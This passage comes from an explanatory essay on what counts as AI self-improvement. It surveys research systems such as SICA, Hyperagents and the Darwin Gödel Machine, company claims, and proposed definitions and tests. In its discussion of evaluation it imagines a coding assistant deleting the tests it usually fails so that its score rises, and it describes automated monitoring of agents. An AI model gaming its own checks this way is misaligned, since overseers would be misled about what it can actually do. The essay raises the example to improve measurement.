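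In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), Ziems, Soylu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning step with reinforcement learning. Optimising the prompts and then the weights improved results by an average of 5 percent over prompt optimisation alone and 3 percent over reinforcement learning alone.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, updated a model's weights and its system prompt at the same time. In each round, their method, E-SPL, tries several system prompts on the same problems and uses the results both to train the weights and to rank the prompts. A reference copy of the model then writes a revised version of the best prompt for later rounds. Because this copy is not the one being trained, the weight updates do not directly make the model better at writing prompts.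 After training on older competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 percent on harder ones with E-SPL, compared with 38.8 percent with reinforcement learning alone. E-SPL also beat prompt evolution alone.

A fourth method, *MetaClaw* (2026), immediately turns failures into new written instructions and updates the model's weights later, when the user is inactive.

| Method | Change to the scaffold | Change to the weights | Schedule |
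|---|---|---|---|
| Soylu and colleagues, July 2024 | Worked examples in prompts | Fine-tuning on successful runs | Prompts, weights, prompts; also shorter sequences |
| Ziems and colleagues, August 2025 | Prompts | Reinforcement learning | Prompts, then weights |
| Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026 | Standing instructions | Reinforcement learning | Both in every round |
| *MetaClaw*, March 2026 | Written skills | Reinforcement learning | Skills after failures, weights during idle time |

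People designed all four schedules. The systems generate the experience and often write the new prompts, but they do not choose whether to change the scaffold or the weights next.

### Is "updates its own weights" a sharp criterion?

Anyone with the weights from before and after a claimed update can compare the two files to see whether any number has changed. The harder questions are which numbers belong to the model, how long a change must last, and whether it matters where a system stores what it has learned.

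**Adapters.** SEAL, TTT-Discover, BetterTogether and E-SPL all use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen. Much of a neural network consists of large tables of numbers, called matrices. For a chosen matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. A and B are stored in a small file called an adapter, which people can attach to the frozen model or remove.

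Adapters should count as weights. An engineer can add BA to W once and store the sum as a single matrix, and the model will give the same output apart from rounding. A strict reader could say that an adapter adds to the model without changing it, but then merging the two files would make the system self-improving, which would be odd. Excluding adapters would also disqualify nearly all of the systems in this section.

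The case is less clear when the trained part is a separate model. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a compact "guidance" model suggests high-level changes, and a much larger model writes the solutions. Only the guidance model is trained. Its weights cannot be added to the larger model's, and its suggestions reach that model as text, much as a prompt would. Training therefore changes some of the system's weights, but not those of the model that writes the solutions. Whether the system meets the criterion depends on which model the criterion refers to.

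**Temporary weights.** A model that reads examples in its prompt often does better on the next one, an effect called in-context learning. Its stored weights stay the same, yet in one simplified type of network the effect is mathematically a weight change. For each earlier piece of text i, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To process a new piece, it computes a query q and combines the values according to how well their keys match it:

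y = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The bracket on the right is a matrix that acts on q as a weight matrix would, and each further piece of text adds a term to it. LoRA's product BA is likewise a sum of such terms, one for each unit of rank. The equation is exact only for this simplified type of model, called a linear transformer. Most current models include an extra step that makes the correspondence less exact. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, trace the idea to networks Schmidhuber developed in the early 1990s, which changed some of their own weights as they ran.

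Here too, a change has to last to count. Otherwise in-context learning would qualify, and every chatbot would count as updating its own weights in every conversation. This requirement also makes TTT-Discover a borderline case, because it does change the model's weights, but the updated weights then have no further use.

Suppose a training program fine-tunes the coding assistant's model one night until it checks how forms encode spaces without needing the note in its memory, and then deletes the note. The agent has gone from (θ, Σ with the note) to (θ′, Σ without it). Under a weights-only criterion, the agent improved itself that night, even though it may fix exactly the same bugs as the day before.

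SEAL's main experiment comes close to this case. The model could already understand the passages when they were in its prompt, and the training moved their content into the weights. Even then, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without the passage. Moving knowledge into the weights frees space in the prompt and lets the model use the knowledge without anyone loading it from memory. But Ren and colleagues treat a skill as the same whether an agent keeps it in a memory entry, a tool or its weights. On that account, where a skill is stored cannot alone determine whether learning it was self-improvement.

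The criterion is fairly precise once someone specifies the model and requires a lasting change. It is stricter than a scaffold criterion in some cases and looser in others. It excludes STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model or agent rewrites the program around it. But it admits a nightly fine-tuning job designed entirely by people, as long as the model supplies the examples. If "weights" covers any numbers that a program adjusts from experience, it may also admit Samuel's checkers program of 1959.

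STaR and SEAL are therefore prior art for a company that distinguishes its system from the Darwin Gödel Machine by its weight updates. Requiring changes to both scaffold and weights is stricter than either criterion alone, but BetterTogether met that requirement in 2024. To exclude BetterTogether, the company would need a further condition, such as requiring the system itself to choose which part to change next, as an agent does in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026).

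## Who does the improving: the system, another model or people

The improver is the component or person that proposes or makes a change, and the target is the component that the change alters. A condition about who chooses the next change concerns the improver, while the weights and scaffold criteria concern only the target. A full account of "self" in "self-improving" must cover both. It must specify whether the improver and the target are the same system, whether the improver itself gets better and carries out the next round, and which decisions people still make.

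### SICA and the separate meta-agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (April 2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison describe SICA, a coding agent they built to improve itself. They found this missing in ADAS, where a meta-agent improves a separate target agent. They also hoped that each gain in SICA's coding ability would help it make the next edit. SICA can edit its entire Python codebase, while the ADAS meta-agent edits a single function.

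SICA repeats a short cycle:

1. The current agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and an archive stores its code and results.
2. A formula picks the best agent in the archive.
3. That agent studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes a new version of the code.
4. The new version becomes the current agent.

The formula rewards speed and low cost as well as correct answers:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

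Here p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost of a problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. Running out of time halves the result. An agent that solves half its problems at $2 and 150 seconds each gets 0.575. Cutting the time to 75 seconds would add 0.0625, as much as solving another 12.5 percent of the problems.

The starting agent could already hand parts of a task to sub-agents, and an "overseer" model checked about every 30 seconds whether it had got stuck or strayed from the task. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 percent to a best of 53 percent. The agent wrote itself better editing tools and a program that finds where code defines a name.

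Progress was uneven, with scores of 44, 27 and 53 percent in three successive iterations, and the tasks behind these scores were also used to help select the agents. Robeyns and colleagues note that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. The agent barely improved on mathematics and science questions. It often just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, which was already good at such questions.

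SICA's design lets a better agent make better edits, but the study did not test whether this happened. That would have required a second run in which the starting agent made every edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers ran such a comparison, so their system's 11-point gain over the comparison run is better evidence of recursion than SICA's larger total gain.

### Where to draw the boundary

In ADAS, a meta-agent changes a target agent, but the meta-agent does not change. On a strict reading, ADAS is therefore not self-improving, because "itself" refers only to the meta-agent. ADAS counts as self-improving only if "itself" refers to the two agents together.

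It is hard to rule out by logic alone that the meta-agent and the agents it designs count as one system, but the boundary can then keep expanding. If the system also includes the engineers, every software company has a self-improving product. A defender of ADAS therefore needs a rule that includes the meta-agent but excludes the engineers. One possible rule counts whatever runs automatically once someone starts the process. This includes ADAS, but also a nightly fine-tuning job whose every step people designed. Another rule counts only what a user would finally receive, which excludes the meta-agent.

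Under the strict reading, SICA agents don't improve themselves either. The agent that makes an edit stays unchanged in the archive, and the edited version is a new program, so each agent improves a copy of itself. Few people would object to calling this self-improvement, because the copy can take over the editing. In ADAS, T′ never edits anything, however good it becomes. The more useful difference between the two systems is therefore whether the improved version does any of the later improving.

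### Hyperagents: making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets that condition only in part. Its agents edit their own code, but a fixed procedure written by people generates the instructions for each edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach works for coding but need not work elsewhere. Learning to write better poems, for example, would not make an agent better at changing its own program. Adding another agent to improve the fixed procedure would not solve the problem, because that agent would itself be fixed.

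A hyperagent combines a task agent, T, and a meta agent, M, in one program that M may rewrite, including the part that contains M. The contrast with ADAS is easy to write down:

ADAS: M(T) = T′

Hyperagent: M(T, M) = (T′, M′)

In a later round, M′ does the editing. The first version was deliberately simple. T made a single call to a language model and returned the answer. M received the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive and the rule for selecting parents came from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

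Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In reward design, it writes the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rules for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each method ran five times, for 100 rounds each time, and the table gives median scores on the final tests.

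| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

In Hyperagents, the fixed meta agent did much worse than the editable one, and the gap was far bigger than in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own ablation. But scores of zero exaggerate the gap. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and almost any properly formatted guess would have scored higher. The agents in successful runs were therefore partly learning how to submit an answer. The Darwin Gödel Machine also came close to Hyperagents when people adapted it by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant.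 The safest reading is that an editable meta agent could do the adapting that people otherwise had to do.

On the coding benchmark Polyglot, Hyperagents' score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. This gain was about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although Hyperagents was not designed specifically for coding.

A further experiment tested directly whether the improver had improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents from finished runs on paper review and reward design and set them to work on something new, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They measured

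imp@50 = (test score of the best agent produced in 50 rounds) − (test score of the starting agent),

and kept each meta agent fixed throughout, so that it could not improve during the test. Starting from the same simple task agent, the original meta agent achieved an imp@50 of 0 and the evolved ones 0.620. Moving only the evolved task agents to the new problem, with the original meta agent doing the editing, gave 0.100. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine runs achieved 0.

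A claim of recursive self-improvement needs this comparison. The evolved meta agents had gained features that are useful for almost any such job. One had written a tracker that recorded which versions scored well. Another feature was a memory of diagnoses, including a note that one version of the paper reviewer was accurate but "too harsh" and that its reasoning should be combined with the better balance of a later version. The format problem also affects this comparison, because the starting agent again scored zero for failing to produce answers in the required form.

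The evidence that such gains build on one another is weaker. When the evolved hyperagents edited themselves for another 200 rounds on the grading task, they reached 0.640, against 0.610 for a run that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave them a head start, but it has not been shown to raise their final score.

Other researchers have tried to select agents for their ability to improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as rating an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore rank highly if the versions derived from it do well.

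Even in Hyperagents, the language model stays frozen, and people set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### What companies say about their own models

Companies that train large models make a different kind of claim, in which staff and existing models usually develop the next model together.

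In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter on "personal superintelligence" that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He identified no system and gave no measurement, so it is unclear from the letter what did the improving, what changed, and what Meta's engineers did.

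OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the training run, manage deployment and interpret test results. The announcement gave these examples without measuring what share of the development they made up. OpenAI's researchers and engineers decided to train the model and assigned Codex these tasks.

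Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has a bolder title than its text. The company wrote that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Of an AI that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, it wrote, "We are not there yet". Its figures cover several different things:

- **Code.** The widely quoted figure of 80 percent refers to code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.
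- **Output.** In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the real figure to be somewhat lower.
- **Experiments with a fixed goal.** Asked to speed up a program that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.
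- **Open-ended research.** Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23 percent for two researchers in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

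In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, a figure meant to summarise the whole process. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the share had risen from 1 percent in March, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. A person still gives Claude a high-level instruction for each task and supervises the work.

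Supervision has to mean something looser than watching each step. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, Reuters reported. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. People could not have read a billion decisions, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

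Other laboratories describe similar arrangements. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models. His remark describes a direction but does not indicate how far the company has gone.

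### Does building a successor count?

When Claude helps to train the next Claude, the existing model's weights, θ₁, do not change, and customers may go on using that model for months. The project produces a second set of weights, θ₂. The new model may have a different design, and its training may have started from random numbers, in which case it inherits nothing directly from θ₁. The old model has contributed code, data or experimental results, much as an engineer would. On a strict reading, it has improved a different model rather than itself.

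OpenAI's example is a little closer to a system changing itself, because early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped with the training of the finished one. But an early version is also a saved set of weights, and using it to find a bug does not change those weights. Whether the two versions are "the same model" depends partly on what OpenAI chose to name them.

Many people still count building a successor as self-improvement, and with reasonable grounds. Good's argument works just as well if each machine designs a better one and is then retired. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine also produce edited copies, so a rule that excludes every successor would exclude them too. People also often use "Claude" for the whole line of models. Anthropic does this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* when it asks how far AI is "building the next version of itself".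 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did the same in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), where he imagines each Claude "built by the version before it, without human involvement".

Without the last three words of that passage, the condition is easy to meet. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani and Ortutay that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Huamani and Ortutay also report that some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Nobody in 2026 could be first under the looser definition, since the practice was already years old, and nobody had yet claimed to have achieved the fully autonomous version with a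 frontier model.

The systems and companies discussed so far compare as follows:

| Case | Improver | Target | Does the improved version help with later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Fixed meta-agent | Separate target agents | No |
| SICA | Best agent so far | A new version of its own code | Yes, if it scores best |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Selected agent, following a separate model's instructions | A copy of its own code | Yes, but the procedure for writing instructions stays fixed |
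| Hyperagents | Meta agent inside the selected program | A copy of the whole program, including the meta agent | Yes |
| Claude at Anthropic | Staff and existing Claude models | The next Claude model | Yes, together with staff |

The Claude row has by far the most capable models and the largest human role. The small research systems run more of the cycle of proposing, testing and adopting changes without people, but only on narrow tasks and with a frozen model.

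### The decisions that people still make

Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate at Stanford on self-improving AI in 2026, thinks setting goals is one of two human contributions that are especially hard to replace. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Yang thinks a truly self-improving system would need only a single instruction, which it would divide into smaller tasks itself. People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

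The other contribution, which Yang considers the main gap, is verification, meaning checking whether what the system has produced is any good. If the system cannot do this, the loop may stop after one round or carry on with a bad change. Yang points out that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code because too often some of it does not work.

Anthropic's own results fit this diagnosis well. Claude's most impressive gains came on jobs with an automatic test, such as the training program, where speed is timed and fixed checks catch errors. The company also reported that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 points in six months. However, another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and it will miss any errors that come from a blind spot the two models share. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's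 code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is useful but leaves many for other checks to catch. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

Claude models can often suggest a better next step when a researcher has made a poor choice, but they do not yet match a good researcher's better decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful approach and asked Claude models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. These choices were easy to beat because Anthropic had deliberately selected mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

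Outside reviewers have since suggested that automation may have gone further than Anthropic had concluded. In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers added that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative.

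Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more optimistic than Yang. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He compared self-improving AI with image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but about to improve rapidly. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't resolve Yang's concern, because people can see at a glance whether a picture looks real, while judging a change to an AI system may take weeks of experiments. Clune also has a stake in the outcome as a founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems.

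In July 2026, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. He helped develop both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, so he was evidently using a stricter standard than either system meets.

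## What a precise definition has to state

Clune's forecast makes sense only under a definition that his own systems do not meet. Many people apply "self-improving" to systems that do much less. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications since 1965 have used for AI that improves AI and for its economic effects. Most appear only in the publication that coined them, but a few, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", came into wider use.

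Terms sometimes changed meaning as they spread. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson coined ASARA for AI systems that could do the work of any remote research employee at a leading AI company. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used the acronym for AI that could replace each of a company's human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The second definition is far more demanding, because it amounts to replacing each researcher with roughly 900.

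"Recursive self-improvement" has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Li and colleagues use it for any repeated process in which a system improves its own future performance, and call their stricter idea "recursive self-design". In everyday discussion, the phrase covers at least three processes: an agent editing its scaffold, AI speeding up the research behind the next model, and a model understanding its own workings well enough to redesign them. Scaffold edits mostly need engineering and tests that use few resources. AI research also needs a lot of computing power and time for experiments. Models that understand and redesign their own workings are still largely speculative.

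### Six definitions compared

In a 2007 talk that Cunningham quotes, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself in order to improve. This excludes a program that makes random changes to itself and keeps the good ones, however well it works, because it doesn't understand its own behaviour. The definition also doesn't require the changes to succeed, so a system that studied its own behaviour, rewrote itself and got worse could still qualify.

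Ren and colleagues do not require understanding, but they do require a lasting change. They write one step of self-improvement, in slightly simplified form, as

A(t+1) = U(A(1), …, A(t), E).

E is what the agent produces by running, such as criticism, proposed edits or records of its attempts. U is the rule that turns E into a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold. U takes all earlier versions of the agent as input, so it can go back to an older one if an update fails. The agent has to produce E, but U can be a program that people wrote. The equation doesn't require A(t+1) to perform better than A(t).

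Li and colleagues set four criteria for recursive self-design:

1. People or programs can inspect and modify the target system.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
3. Feedback from an external task influences which versions survive.
4. Surviving versions can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

They judge that the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four and that Gödel Agent partly meets each. ShinkaEvolve, a Sakana AI system in which language models evolve other programs, falls short on the last because the system that improves the programs mostly does not evolve itself. This criterion is weaker than it sounds, since a surviving version has to be the starting point for later edits but doesn't have to make them. ADAS could therefore meet it even though its meta-agent never changes.

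*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers along two axes. One axis is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator (whatever decides which version is better), or AI research itself. The other is loop closure, meaning how much of the process runs without human review. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may judge the changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may generate, check and apply changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second of these three groups.

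Chen, Wang and Qu's basic definition is the broadest of the six because it includes any system that helps improve its own outputs. A chatbot that corrects a draft would count, even if it retains nothing from the correction in the next conversation. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. They acknowledge that their axes cannot show whether a system's goal is still the right one, or whether a series of improvements belongs to one continuously developing system.

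Jack Clark offered two definitions in his June 2026 newsletter, and Cunningham also quotes them. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their productivity. The prosaic version does not require any AI system to change itself, because it describes a speedup of a whole company, including its staff.

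| Definition | What changes | Who produces the change | Must it last? | Must performance rise? | Must the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | The system | The system, from an understanding of its behaviour | Not stated | No, the aim is enough | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Weights or scaffold | The agent supplies the evidence; an outside program may apply it | Yes | Not in the equation | No |
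| Li and colleagues | Code, prompts, memory, tools or workflow | An AI-driven process | Yes | Feedback must guide selection | No |
| Chen, Wang and Qu | The system or its outputs | The system, at least in part | No | Yes, according to some evaluator | No |
| Clark, prosaic | A laboratory's productivity | Staff and AI together | Yes, since it compounds | Yes | Not stated |
| Clark, maximalist | A successor system | An AI system alone | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

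### Boundary, target and approval

A definition precise enough to settle a priority claim has to state more than any of these six does. It has to state the system's boundary first, because the rest of the definition depends on it. The dispute over ADAS, for example, is only about where that boundary lies, so no further experiment could resolve it.

A definition has to state what the system changes, because some changes make its score meaningless. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined the evidence in 114 studies of systems that improve through repeated changes, and distinguished changes to the current answer, to something the system keeps, to the improver, and to the evaluator. If the coding assistant deletes the tests it usually fails from its own test suite, the change lasts and the score goes up, but the assistant fixes no more bugs than before.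 Banning changes to the evaluator would exclude what Chen, Wang and Qu regard as the most ambitious kind of self-improvement. It is better to allow them and measure progress with a separate test that the system cannot edit.

The next field records who proposes a change and who approves it. Without this field, a nightly fine-tuning script looks much like A-Evolve-Training, a system that Chen, Wang and Qu describe, because both train a model in repeated rounds. But A-Evolve-Training ran for several weeks with no person in the loop, proposing changes to the data and the training recipe, launching the runs, reading the results and selecting what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat, and it changed its search in response. People had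 still set the objective and the range of what it could try.

### Duration and the held-out test

A definition that ignores duration counts an assistant's second attempt at fixing a login bug as self-improvement, even if no change persists afterward. A definition that requires lasting change must also state how long the change must last, whether until the end of the task, the end of the session or the installation of the next model. Whether TTT-Discover's weight updates qualify depends on which of these the definition requires.

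The need for a held-out test is easiest to see with a system that does not improve at all. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyse a loop that tries one new version after another and adopts any version that beats the current score. In their example no new version is actually better, and the scores differ only by luck. After 99 worthless proposals, the loop will on average have adopted about four of them. Its reported gain will average

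2.51 × σ,

where σ (sigma) is the typical size of the random error in a score. For an assistant that fixes 40 percent of bugs, measured on 100 bugs, σ is about 5 percentage points. The loop would therefore report an improvement of about 12 points when nothing has improved. On fresh bugs, the expected gain is zero. The calculation assumes that luck varies independently from version to version, which is not quite true in practice, so it illustrates the size of the danger and does not give a correction to subtract from real results.

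A definition should name both the test and the grader, because a grader that shares the system's blind spots can miss its errors even on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured by a hidden check, did not change. In their own sample, 60 percent of the 90 studies that called their system recursively self-improving reported results on tasks that had not been used to select versions of it.

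### Whether the ability to improve gets better

A rising score does not show that the improver is getting better, because some agents are easier to improve than others. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any improver can add 10 points to A or 80 points to B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one will look 70 points better even though the two are equally good. The same problem arises within a single run, because the improver and the agent it works on change together.

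To address this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a swap test, in which the old and new improvers start from identical agents with the same budget, and an independent test scores the agents they produce. This is stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation with a fixed editor. In that ablation, the editors in the two runs were working on different agents after a few rounds, so the 11-point difference between the runs does not measure how much better the later editors were. The Hyperagents transfer experiment comes closer to a swap test because its old and new meta agents started from the same task agent.

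Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some comparison, but only four ran a swap test, which compares earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets.

### Outside help and the number of rounds

Outside help can produce a gain that looks like the system's own, as when Gödel Agent got its best mathematics score mainly by calling stronger models. Extra computation can do the same and is easier to miss. An assistant that has taught itself to make ten attempts at every bug should be compared with the original assistant given ten attempts, since repeated guessing also raises scores. Published papers do not always make it easy to check whether computing budgets matched. When an independent coder reviewed the improver comparisons for Chen, Zhu and Zheng, half of the 16 disagreements with the earlier coding were only about whether a study had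 stated that the budgets matched.

A precise definition has to state the number of rounds, because one lucky edit doesn't show that a system keeps improving. A claim of steady progress needs a held-out score for each round, since a large gain in the first round can account for the whole difference between start and finish. It also helps to state how many times the developers ran the whole process from the beginning. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete runs.

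With these fields filled in, the conditions themselves can be short. A system has improved itself if something inside its boundary proposed a change to something else inside it, or to itself, if the change was in place for later tasks, and if

u(A′) > u(A).

Here A and A′ are the system before and after the change, and u is its expected score on held-out tasks with a fixed budget. The system has improved itself recursively if its new improver, I′, also carries out later rounds and

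g(s, I′) > g(s, I),

where g(s, I) is the expected held-out gain that improver I achieves from a starting agent s with a fixed budget. These conditions leave out approval, outside help and the number of rounds. Developers should state them anyway, so that readers can see how much the system did alone and how likely it is to do it again.

### Four examples

In an invented example, four coding assistants each fix 40 of 100 held-out bugs at the start. The first saves notes about its work. A fixed script retrains the second every night on the assistant's own repairs that passed the tests. A company trains the third on answers from a stronger model that fixes 70 of the 100 bugs. The fourth rewrites its own editing tool.

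| Field | Saves notes | Retrained nightly | Learns from a stronger model | Rewrites its editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Model and scaffold | Model and training script | The weaker model | Model and scaffold |
| What changes | Memory | Weights | Weights | A tool |
| Who proposes | The model | The script, using the model's repairs | Engineers, using the stronger model's answers | The model |
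| Who approves | Nobody | An automatic pass mark | Engineers | An automatic test |
| How long it lasts | Until someone deletes the note | Until the next retraining | Until the next training run | Until the next rewrite |
| Held-out bugs fixed | 40, then 43 | 40, then 46 | 40, then 60 | 40, then 50 |
| Does the improver get better? | Not tested | No, the script is fixed | No | Yes, in a swap test |
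| Outside help | Users' corrections | The script and tests | The answers and the training | The tests |
| Rounds | 200 tasks | 30 nights | One | Five |

The weaker model gains the most, but its improvement has the weakest claim to being self-improvement because the proposals all come from outside its boundary. Widening the boundary to include the stronger model does not help the claim much, because the pair is no more capable than before. It could already fix 70 bugs by using the stronger model, and after the training it can still fix only 70. The training may still have given the company a cheaper assistant, which is useful.

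Whether the nightly case counts as self-improvement depends on what the system includes. If it includes the script, the system meets the conditions for self-improvement but not for recursion, because the script never changes. If the system is only the model, the change comes from outside it, even though the model supplied the examples.

In the swap test for the last assistant, the old and new versions might each get a copy of the original agent and make ten edits to it. If the old version raises the score from 40 to 47 and the new one raises it to 52, the new version is a better improver by five points. Once the new version also makes the later edits, the assistant meets the conditions for recursive self-improvement. Yet it has changed only one tool and would be far from anything Good described, so a system can meet a precise definition without being important.

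The published definitions classify the four assistants quite differently:

| Definition | Saves notes | Retrained nightly | Learns from a stronger model | Rewrites its editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Arguable | No | No | Yes, if reading its own logs counts as understanding |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Only if feedback decides which notes stay | No, the script is not an AI-driven modifier | No | Yes |
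| Chen, Wang and Qu | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clark, prosaic | No | No | No | No |
| Clark, maximalist | No | No | No | No |

Small changes to an example can change whether it meets a definition. If the weaker model wrote its own answers and the stronger one only graded them, the example would meet Ren and colleagues' definition, because the training data would come from the model's own attempts. SEAL worked in much this way, with GPT‑4.1 as the grader. Any of the four examples could meet Clark's prosaic version if the assistant sped up a laboratory's research enough for the gains to compound.

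### Does self-improvement need a threshold?

One might object that self-improvement is a continuum and that looking for a dividing line is a mistake. Anthropic's essay describes a gradual progression from people writing all the code to AI systems that train their successors. On this view, the question of which AI was the first to improve itself has no exact answer.

The objection is largely right that the technology develops continuously, and someone who only wants to understand a system needs only to read its entry for each field. But a claim to be first needs a threshold, because it means that no earlier system had crossed that threshold. A promise to take precautions once AI begins to improve itself needs one too, just as a speed limit has to be a specific number even though speed is continuous.

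Systems also differ along more than one continuum. The Darwin Gödel Machine is ahead of Anthropic's models in loop closure but behind them in range, so neither is further along overall.

A definition can set precise thresholds on a continuous scale. Cunningham's collection includes three that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2026 for any sector of the economy. Applied to AI research, "adequacy" is the point at which removing all the people would no longer stop progress completely. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. Two observers could still disagree about whether a company had reached parity, but they would agree on what parity means.

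### Thresholds in two safety frameworks

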